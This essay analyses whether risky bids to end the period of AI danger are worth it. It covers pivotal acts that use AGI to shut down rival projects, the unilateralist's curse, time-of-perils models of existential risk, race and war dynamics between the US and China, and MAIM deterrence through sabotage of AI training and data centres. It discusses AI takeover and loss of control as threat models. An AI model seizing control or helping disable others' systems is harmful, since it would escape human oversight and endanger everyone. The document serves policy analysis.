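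Forethought gives a numerical example of a milder case, in which a well-run world and a badly-run world are equally likely. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and its future is worth 19 per cent of the best feasible one. The badly-run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. The average future is therefore worth 10 per cent. But if somebody averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, and its future is worth only 1.9 per cent on average. Averting the catastrophe therefore achieves about a fifth of what one would estimate from the average future.

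This problem is worst for emergency plans. A government is most likely to try a desperate exit when rivals are racing, institutions are weak and trust is low. Those conditions also make the exit more likely to end in a bad regime, so an estimate of b taken from ordinary times would be too low.

The worlds in greatest danger of AI takeover could also be the ones most worth saving. Forethought mentions that AI may turn out to need far less computing power than people think, which would make takeover more likely, but the same computers could also produce more value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. It is therefore a mistake to concentrate on early dates merely because the danger is greatest then.

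This reasoning is hard to turn into advice. Lukas Gloor, one of Trammell's readers, wrote in 2022 that he often used it to set priorities but was not sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion. The arithmetic is sound, but to use it a planner must know how two unknown quantities are related, which may be harder than estimating either of them.

### Using a formula whose inputs nobody can measure

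No one has measured r, let alone s, b or v. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries choosing between a race to superintelligence and a pause, has to base its estimate of the chance of catastrophe on surveys of experts. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a nearly equally bad outcome. An earlier survey put the total chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. The paper uses 15 per cent and notes significant uncertainty.

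A planner who put these figures into the example would go ahead at 5 per cent and wait at 15. She would also risk counting some futures twice, because the paper's catastrophes include the irreversible subversion of the world's institutions, which she may have already counted as lock-in under b. She can't get s or b from a general survey about AI, because they depend on the particular plan.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers in decisions at all. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes them as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why past data are little help. Forecasters can extrapolate from past terrorist attacks to larger ones, but AI has caused too few deaths to give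 a trend. Even a good trend would describe only today's technology, while people are worried about later systems.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has usually been right, and that they work well alongside tools such as scenario planning. But this accountability is weak for forecasts about the end of the world, because nobody can build a track record on them, even if they can build one on how fast AI improves.

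A better defence of the formula is that b affects the decision whether or not anyone writes it down. A minister who approves a crash programme has either judged that tyranny is unlikely enough or forgotten to consider it. The formula lets anyone work out what she would have to believe to justify her choice. In the example, the gamble is worse than waiting at any level of risk if the regime is worth less than −0.25, or if a failure leaves a world worth less than about 0.27. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether the values fall above or below these thresholds.

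In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses a model to calculate the value of reducing extinction risk under many combinations of assumptions, and leaves readers to choose among them. The result depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts, and he tries periods from one year to 2,000 years. A law limiting the computing power used for AI might survive only until the next election, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. He still assumes that nothing after an extinction has any value, because relaxing that assumption would mean starting again with a different approach.

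*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes a middle position. It distinguishes between following one chain of estimates to its conclusion and weighing several separate perspectives, with less weight for the shaky ones. A single chain is useful for discussion and discovery because everyone can see the assumptions, but it is a poor way to make a final decision because one missing or misjudged number can ruin it. For example, the economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that must hold for having one's body frozen after death to be worthwhile, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the right figure for just one of them were 1 in 100,000, the calculation would be worthless.

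The simple case for the gamble left out two kinds of outcome, and the fuller formula may also be missing something. Under GiveWell's approach, the formula's result would be one consideration alongside the record of similar schemes and the opinions of experts outside the project. Bostrom likewise advises readers of his models not to fixate on the specific numbers.

When a planner does use numbers, how she averages them matters. Suppose she thinks r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 30 per cent. The ordinary average is 15.5 per cent and the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about 5.5 per cent, so they fall on opposite sides of the 10 per cent break-even. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that ordinary averages mislead when an estimate multiplies many uncertain probabilities, because a few very high possibilities dominate the result. He arrives at a 1.6 per cent risk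 of catastrophe from AI that escapes control. When readers of the forum version disputed his averaging, he conceded there was a reasonable argument for the ordinary kind. The ordinary average is the right one for an expected-value decision, provided r is not linked to the other inputs, because the harm in the 30 per cent case counts in full even if that case is untypical.

GiveWell also expects mistakes in such calculations to lean toward optimism, because people overlook the ways a plan can go wrong more often than the ways it can go right. The people who know most about a risky AI project are usually those who want to carry it out. If they overstate the chance of a good outcome by only ten percentage points and understate the chance of lock-in by the same amount, the break-even risk in the example doubles, and no outsider could show that they were wrong.

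## What is left if the attempt fails or buys only time?

In the running example, a failed attempt leaves a world worth 0.5, slightly less than the 0.6 from waiting. That figure covers very different situations. The group may have destroyed half of its rivals' computers and made an enemy of every government, or it may have gained a thousand quiet years with no plan for what comes after. Either way, people still have to find an exit, so the value of what is left depends mostly on how good their next chance is.

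### Harm from the plan itself

Some of the damage can come before anyone acts, as the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He considers an organisation that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. This includes force that hurts nobody, such as wiping competitors' data, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threatening to do so.

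Such an organisation has to hire people who will treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects its neighbours to stop cooperating with it. As it grows, its employees no longer all know one another, and they start to suspect newcomers of disloyalty to the plan. If the team obtains a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them. Other companies also learn from staff who change jobs that somebody is willing to destroy their property, so they race harder and take more risks.

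The plan frightens the organisation's rivals, which lowers the value of waiting, W, even if the attempt never happens. A lower W raises the break-even risk, so the plan makes the organisation's own gamble look more justified.

Critch agrees with the planners that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't agree that the first team must therefore shut the others down. Before that team has AGI, it will probably have other startling capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He even thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes spreading the work across many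 institutions.

Several people replied that this was wishful. In the discussion beneath *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. That should be an easier case than AI, because people already understand the danger of a plague and no giant industry depends on the research. Yudkowsky called Critch's emergency capability "obviously impossible in real life" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first. Commenting on Critch's sequel, Yudkowsky added that the cooperative version sounds less frightening only because it is vague. If a worldwide network is to shut down rogue AI, somebody has to monitor every computer, deal with countries that refuse, and make sure that the enforcers stay friendly to the public. These problems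 raise questions about bad lock-in that supporters of a cooperative route also have to answer.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected mainly to the stigma around discussing pivotal acts. He thinks most of humanity's hope lies in such an act, but he argues that even someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance of needing one should want people to discuss the idea openly. Otherwise a team may rush into it at the last minute instead of after decades of thought. He also argues that abstaining from pivotal acts might be safe only in a narrow sense. When American regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from the tests themselves, but the lack of testing caused much more harm.

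Wentworth thought that one actor was much more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together. Critch objected that he was judging the act alone and ignoring the years of intending it that must come first. Wentworth replied that he saw the argument, but that aiming for a unilateral act still raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after others reacted to the intention, and that this outweighed everything else. Neither offered a way to measure the harm the intention does. Another commenter doubted that the harm was large, since companies already have ample reasons to race. That doubt is hard to dismiss, because one more secret plan would probably change little in an industry that is already racing hard, though it could matter a great deal among companies that had begun to trust each other. About a year later, Wentworth softened his view slightly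 because the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping AI development.

A reader in the thread asked what the team would do the day after melting everyone's GPUs, the chips that run AI. The reader expected governments to treat the team as an enemy and rebuild the factories, so that the race would resume in a more hostile world. Wentworth agreed that melting the chips would not be a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones. The reader concluded that the team would in effect have to become a world government, and that an AI able to manage this safely would be not much easier to build than a fully aligned one. If the reader is right, a modest act of sabotage should be counted as a failed attempt even if it goes to plan.

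### The most optimistic group moves first

One commenter suggested, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that good people who find themselves able to commit one should do so. They would still have to weigh the risk that their own AI is unaligned against the risk of letting someone else go first. The commenter saw this as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get it systematically wrong.

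When several teams have the same goals and any of them can take a step alone, the one that acts is usually the one that most overestimated the step's value, even if no team is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem. Each team estimates honestly, but with some error, whether the step would do good, and the step happens if even one decides in favour. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated what the item is worth.

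The effect is large in the running example, where the true chance of a good secure state, once catastrophe has been avoided, is 50 per cent. Suppose five governments estimate that chance independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest of the five estimates will average about 62 per cent. If the government with the highest estimate lowers its estimate of the chance of failure by the same amount, it calculates a break-even risk of about 18 per cent, while the true figure is 10. It would go ahead at an immediate risk of 15 per cent, wrongly believing that this was below break-even.

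More actors make this worse. If each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad plan, the chance that at least one does is 58 per cent with five actors and more than 80 per cent with ten.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity: actors in this position should give weight to what the others think and lean towards what the group would decide. A government that alone wants to act should suspect its own estimate. The simplest remedy is for everyone to compare estimates first, but a group planning to disable its rivals' computers can hardly ask those rivals to check its figures. Conformity can also lead the world to pass up a gamble worth taking, because if everyone must consent, the most pessimistic actor decides.

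### Trying again

After a failure, the same group or another one may try again. In the example, each try has a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the world avoids catastrophe, there is a 50 per cent chance of a good secure state, 20 per cent of bad lock-in and 30 per cent of failure. If these odds are the same for every try, 27 per cent of tries fail and leave the world exposed, while the other 73 per cent end in catastrophe, a good secure state or bad lock-in. If people keep trying until one of those three outcomes occurs, the final chance of each is its chance on a single try divided by 0.73.

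| Ending | After one try | After trying until it is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 13.7% |
| Bad lock-in | 18% | 24.7% |
| Good secure state | 45% | 61.6% |
| Still exposed | 27% | 0% |

Continuing to try after failures raises the chances of the secure state and of both disasters in the same proportion. If the regime is worth 0.1, the whole campaign is worth about 0.64, slightly better than waiting, which is worth 0.6. A failed attempt would do little harm if second chances were as good as first ones.

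The odds are probably worse on a second try. The group can't surprise its rivals twice, and they will be readier to strike back. Even if the world has become no more hostile, the failure is evidence that the plan was flawed. Suppose the planners first gave even odds that their method was sound. Suppose also that, if they survive a try, a sound method has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of failure, while an unsound one has a 30 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of failure. Before the first try, the overall chances are 50 per cent for success and 30 per cent for failure. But an unsound method fails five times as often, so after one failure the chance that the method is unsound rises to five in six. The chance of success on the next try, if they survive it, drops to about 37 per cent.

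The two effects can be combined. If every later try carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and survivors have a 35 per cent chance of the secure state and the same chance of bad lock-in, the value of the campaign falls to about 0.58, below the value of waiting. After a first failure, the later tries are worth only 0.41 and stopping is worth 0.5, so a sensible group would stop. But if others can also act, the most optimistic of them may still go ahead.

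A failure could also improve the odds. Engineers might discover what went wrong, or a near-disaster might frighten governments into an agreement they had resisted for years. This seems more likely after a harmless failure in a laboratory than after sabotage abroad, because the planners would then need their victims to trust them.

### How much is partial safety worth?

Partial exits are harder to value, because their worth depends on how far the danger falls and how long it stays low. Toby Ord devised a simple model that helps with this, and Thomas Adamczewski later set it out at greater length. The philosopher David Thorstad extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and later in *High risk, low reward*.

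The model assumes that every century humanity survives is equally valuable, that each century carries the same risk q of an existential catastrophe, and that nothing after a catastrophe has any value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − q, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − q)², and so on. Adding these up for ever gives the expected value of the future, measured in centuries:

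(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + … = (1 − q)/q.

| Risk per century | Value of the future, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.1% for 1,000 years, then 20% | about 14 |

Permanently halving a risk of 20 per cent per century adds only five centuries to the expected future. A thousand-year lull adds ten, the length of the lull itself. If we count a permanent risk of 0.1 per cent per century as a good secure state and give it a value of 1, the lull is worth 0.014 and the permanent halving 0.009.

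Thorstad uses the model to argue against a common belief among people who worry about existential risk, that reducing the risk has astronomical value because the risk is so high. If the risk never falls, a high risk makes the future short, so there is less to save. Surviving this century gains it and everything that follows, worth 1/q centuries in all. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.1 × q, and multiplying the two gives a gain of a tenth of a century, whatever q is. Even cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20 per cent to 18, would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

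Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk now by less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth as much as 49,950 centuries like the present one when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad finds that the best way to combine high risk now with astronomical value from reducing it is the *time of perils* hypothesis, under which risk stays high for a while and then drops to a very low level. The drop has to be deep. With risk at 20 per cent a century for two centuries, the expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1 per cent a century, 16 if it is 0.1 per cent and 160 if it is 0.01 per cent. The drop also has to come soon. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries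 instead of two, the gain of 160 centuries falls to 3. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and one for a year. The first should do all she can to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has left.

Despite these results, the same model can favour gambling for a lull, because it makes waiting look even worse. Someone who expects a 20 per cent risk in every century for ever values the present course at 4 centuries and the lull at 14, and should accept an immediate risk of up to 71 per cent to get the lull. That conclusion depends mostly on assuming that the risk will never fall if we wait. If waiting offers even a 10 per cent chance of soon reaching a permanent risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth about 103 centuries, far more than a lull with no such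 chance.

The lull could also lead to lasting safety. If people have the same 10 per cent chance of finding it by the end of the thousand years, the lull's value rises from 14 centuries to about 112. Nearly all of that value depends on how people use the time. A temporary exit therefore justifies a large immediate risk only if it makes people much more likely to find a permanent one, and the planners should be able to explain why it would.

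### Could the danger fall far enough, and stay down?

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a deep and lasting fall in risk, and finds none of them sufficient. One is that humanity will become wiser. He finds that this argument lacks detail, and that the effects he can quantify are too small. For example, if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, but he thinks the risk would have to fall by orders of magnitude more than that.

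A 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason to expect risk to fall. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about survival, so they spend more on safety, and risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments. But in the model consumption drives the danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. Safety research can itself create dangerous technology. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but countries have a strong incentive to leave global safety to others.

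The third reason is space settlement. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

He sets aside the argument that matters most to the gamble. In a footnote he mentions that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by placing civilisation under a single entity that can manage existential risks, but he says the question is too large for the paper. His conclusion therefore shows what the gamblers' exit must achieve without refuting their case for it. His example of how AI might achieve it is a concentration of power, which could also produce bad lock-in.

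A Rethink Priorities report by David Bernard on the AI version of the argument lists 18 premises that the full argument may need, from "it will become possible to build advanced planning AI" to disputed claims about ethics. Bernard doesn't defend a probability for any of them, but he thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low one, perhaps below 1 per cent. He gives an example in which the premises are independent and each has a 75 per cent chance of being true, which makes the chance that all 18 are true 0.56 per cent.

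Bernard warns that this kind of multiplication can mislead, and it is very sensitive to the inputs. At 95 per cent each, the answer would be 40 per cent. The premises also support each other, since an AI able to stop every pandemic could probably stop a rogue AI as well. And most of them concern whether AI is dangerous at all or whether a long future would be overwhelmingly valuable. Only five bear directly on whether safety would last:

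- aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks
- it can also stop any misaligned AI that appears later
- it stays aligned indefinitely
- no bad actor ever gains control of it
- no unknown danger defeats it

Five premises at 75 per cent each give a combined probability of about 24 per cent, which is far from negligible. The premises are still demanding, because two of them include "ever" or an equivalent, and a project that succeeds on launch day has not yet met either.

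Danger could also return from a source other than AI. *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023), a summary of Muñoz Morán's model for Rethink Priorities, treats the time of perils as one case of a broader "Great Filters Hypothesis", in which humanity passes through several periods of unusually high risk. An exit from the acute risk period would get humanity through one of them. If three more followed, each with a 50% chance of survival, only one in eight of the worlds that escaped AI would survive them all. Reducing risk is vastly valuable in only some of the model's 20 combinations of risk and growth. Those cases generally require long-lasting reductions, which Muñoz Morán thinks may be implausible.

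Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, is more hopeful. In an online reply to Thorstad, he argued that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and countries not involved in a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter. Local production would let industry recover after a disruption, and space settlements would add protection. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it happens to reach a stable state, and then to stay there.

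He adds a point about averages that the constant-risk model leaves out. If the long-run risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent a century, the average risk is about 10 per cent, and a constant risk at that level would give a future worth about nine centuries. But the average value of the two possible futures is about 500 centuries, because nearly all the value lies in the safer one. After ten centuries of survival, the chance of being in the safer world would have risen from 50 to 90 per cent. So dismissing the astronomical value of an exit requires extreme confidence that deep safety is out of reach, and Thorstad's criticism of three arguments doesn't justify that much confidence.

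Shulman argues persuasively that lasting safety is possible. His list is less useful for estimating how likely a particular gamble is to achieve it, because several items assume that AI already works as intended and that institutions use it well. For example, AI police that could enforce a good treaty for billions of years could also enforce a tyrant's rule for that long.

### Rushing after the race is over

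A lull is worth having if people use it, but they may not, even when nobody is racing them any more. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), a post on an online forum, argues that removing every outside rival still leaves *internal time pressure*, which arises when a faction of the winning group fears losing control to the others.

Its main scenario makes the winners' position as comfortable as possible. A team has been enhancing its own members' intelligence, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of them in case of side effects. It builds a limited AI that copies their minds into software, gives them unlimited time, keeps them sane and removes all danger from competing projects. They can launch a second AI, which will reorganise the world, by majority vote. They can also vote to take away members' say if an enhancement has gone wrong.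 They plan to spend a very long time studying a popular proposal for the second AI's goals.

Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the procedure has changed their values. The other members could find out at any moment and take away their votes. Waiting means losing all influence over how the second AI works, so they push to launch while they still can. They are the cleverest people present and probably the most persuasive, and they can truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because the next enhancement might produce minds with alien values.

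The harm comes from launching before anyone has studied the proposal properly. People who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal may be poor at spotting what is wrong with the goal, just as the engineers who put a man on the moon were not experts on the project's effects on society. The post's example is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. In this version, simulated delegates bargain on everyone's behalf, which gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others. An AI that carried it out faithfully could therefore create a world far worse than extinction. The flaw went unnoticed for years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

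According to the post, each detail makes the story less likely, and the story is only a counterexample to the belief that there will be plenty of time later to study an AI's goals. A second scenario relies on far less science fiction. A large population controls the limited AI, and launching the second AI requires a two-thirds vote in a referendum. The current majority has enough support for its preferred goals, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support stands at 70 per cent and falls by one point a year, the majority has a little over three years to act, even if the limited AI could keep the world safe for a thousand years.

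The more worrying version is a rush to act before an election or a change of leader, since ordinary politics already gives people plenty of reasons to hurry then. They would feel this pressure because the winner of the vote would settle the future permanently. A constitution that protected the losers' interests would give each side less reason to rush, but the people who had just won the race would have to agree to it. The post recommends studying possible goals for AI now, because finding a flaw in a proposal is much easier than finding a flawless proposal, and once someone has described the flaw, people are unlikely to launch the proposal by mistake.

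The post's original title said that "a Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time. In the comments, Wentworth objected that something that doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Martin Randall replied that Arbital's own examples include the copied researchers, who might still fail to solve alignment, and Wentworth agreed. The title changed anyway, because "pivotal" implied that launching the limited AI was good, which the story was meant to leave open. Another commenter noted that people may not be able to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal. The team in the story would have had to decide whether to launch its limited AI before knowing which members would later want to hurry.

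## What happens when one side gets ahead but cannot finish?

A team that has shut down every outside project may still rush because of internal divisions. A country with a large but incomplete lead also faces rivals who can fight back. Suppose the United States expects its AI to let it overpower China two years from now but cannot do so today. China's government can foresee this and has two years to prevent it.

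A partial lead can be more dangerous than either parity or complete dominance, because the weaker side has both a reason to attack and the means. At parity, neither side expects to be overpowered soon, and under complete dominance the weaker side can no longer fight back.

Suppose China's government cares only about staying independent, and thinks an attack on American data centres has a 60 per cent chance of achieving this and a 40 per cent chance of ending in a lost or ruinous war. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of American domination is above 40 per cent if it waits. At parity it might put that chance at 10 per cent and wait. If the Americans pull ahead and the chance rises to 70 per cent, attacking doubles its chance of staying independent from 30 to 60 per cent. Once the American lead is complete, an attack would almost certainly fail, so China would no longer have this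 reason to launch one.

America could try to prevent the attack by promising to leave China alone. With the chance of domination at 70 per cent, the promise would work only if China saw at least a 43 per cent chance that a dominant America would keep it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of artificial superintelligence (ASI) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney explains why that is hard to achieve. Little that America says before it wins can bind it afterwards, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. America could design the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. Delaney doubts that America would accept such a strict constraint, and it would also have to convince China that the AI really had the rule.

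A war of this kind would probably leave survivors who still had to deal with AI, so in the running example it counts as a failure. If a quarter of failures ended in a war that left a world worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, the average value after a failure would fall to 0.4, and the break-even risk would drop from 10 to about 6 per cent.

### Three barriers to winning

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the assumptions used to justify it. It grants that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these assumptions it derives three barriers that a state would have to overcome in turn.

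The first barrier is war with another great power. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that country's nuclear deterrent, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Either might gamble on a limited attack, which would have to come before the project was finished. It might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that America would not risk all-out nuclear war in reply.

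Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and none of them helps the racer. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, so there would be nobody to beat. America might try to hide its progress, but a project that large would be visible from its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no spare time for safety.

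If rivals can steal the research, they keep up, and the project has helped to arm them. Better security can prevent this, but it doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't steal the research have more reason to attack.

The second barrier is keeping control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely in the same scenarios where racing could be worthwhile. A decisive lead probably requires a sudden jump in ability, since gradual progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. But such a jump leaves developers very little time to test whether control methods that worked on one system still work on a far more capable one.

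Concentration of power at home is the last barrier. The few people who controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, rushed project would also leave little room for public oversight. Whether the resulting regime could make itself permanent is a separate question.

The paper gives no odds. As an illustration, if a state had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the three barriers, given that it had passed the earlier ones, its chance of passing all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance overall, it would need about 93 per cent at each.

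| How the attempt ends | Chance |
|---|---|
| Great-power war | 20% |
| Loss of control | 16% |
| Concentration of power at home | 12.8% |
| Past all three barriers | 51.2% |

If a war leaves a world worth 0.3 and the regime is worth 0.1, as in the running example, the whole attempt is worth about 0.585, compared with 0.6 for waiting. So someone who thought each barrier was fairly easy to pass could still conclude that the race was not worth starting.

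### How much trust does restraint need?

Many people who accept these dangers think the race will happen anyway because it is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will. They illustrate the trust dilemma with the following values, with America's listed first in each pair.

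| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, America would do better by racing whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

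How much trust America needs also depends on the value of racing alone. With the values in the table, America should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that threshold would rise to one in two. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement, which is true if a lone racer does nearly as badly as they assume.

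Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. America believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it made America more than 90 per cent confident that China was holding back.

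That example leaves out war and tyranny at home. If America had only a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three barriers, and counted every other result as a total loss, it should hold back once it was more than 51 per cent confident that China would too. The three barriers therefore reduce how much America must trust China before holding back, but it still needs some trust.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

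*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the fear of attack could keep the peace. The paper calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, any state that tries to seize a monopoly on power through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

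A rival has reason to do this whether or not it expects the leader to keep control of the AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would leave everyone else unable to resist the leader.

The sabotage could start quietly, with spies learning what the project is doing and hackers or blackmailed insiders then tampering with the training so that the finished AI performs badly. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving the computers underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

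In one of the paper's scenarios, an American project outpaces China and nobody sabotages it. The Americans keep control of their AI as it improves itself, but it never becomes a superintelligence or produces a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation, so America has made an enemy without gaining the means to defeat it.

Delaney reviews the criticisms of this theory and breaks the theory into three claims. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all power at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per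 cent chance that deterrence works as described.

The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and America does not back down. Delaney doesn't calculate this, but it matters as much as the 25 per cent, because deterrence through sabotage is most dangerous when only one side is deterred.

Much of the difficulty is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. An AI project can add computers a few at a time without ever crossing a line as clear as a nuclear strike. Supporters reply that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result. China could also start with small attacks, which would show America where the limits were before anyone used missiles.

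Deterrence also depends on keeping the projects vulnerable. According to Delaney, someone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres far from cities and military bases, and stop short of the highest level of computer security. Someone who wants America to race should instead protect the data centres as thoroughly as possible. Weak security helps rivals watch and sabotage a project, but also steal from it.

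Even successful sabotage would be only a partial exit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. Its length would depend on whether each side could be sure the other had no secret project.

### Why try to get ahead at all?

The case for racing is strongest for someone who thinks China will race whatever America does. In the table above, America then gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Parity is also dangerous, because neither project can stop to test a system without falling behind. That is why Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to use part of it for safety work.

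Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply of chips and restricting its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would then offer AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries accepted, its remaining opponents would become isolated, until they too were better off joining. If this worked, the coalition could achieve an exit without a war or total dominance.

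Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a race would bring three dangers at once: America could lose, the race could start a war, and humans could lose control of AI altogether. They reply to Aschenbrenner that his plan needs several things to go right. America must reach superintelligence before China decides on preventive war. It must then either frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It must also want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the current administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

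They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over apparently harmless research. But America risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and the danger would rise if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and go to war expecting to win.

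It may be impossible for any side to turn a lead in AI into a decisive win. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find submarines and disable missiles. But Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. Delaney points out that a country can keep hackers out of its nuclear command system by disconnecting it from outside networks. Delaney adds that tiny drones might block most missile launchers, but dozens of warheads could survive and would probably be launched in retaliation.

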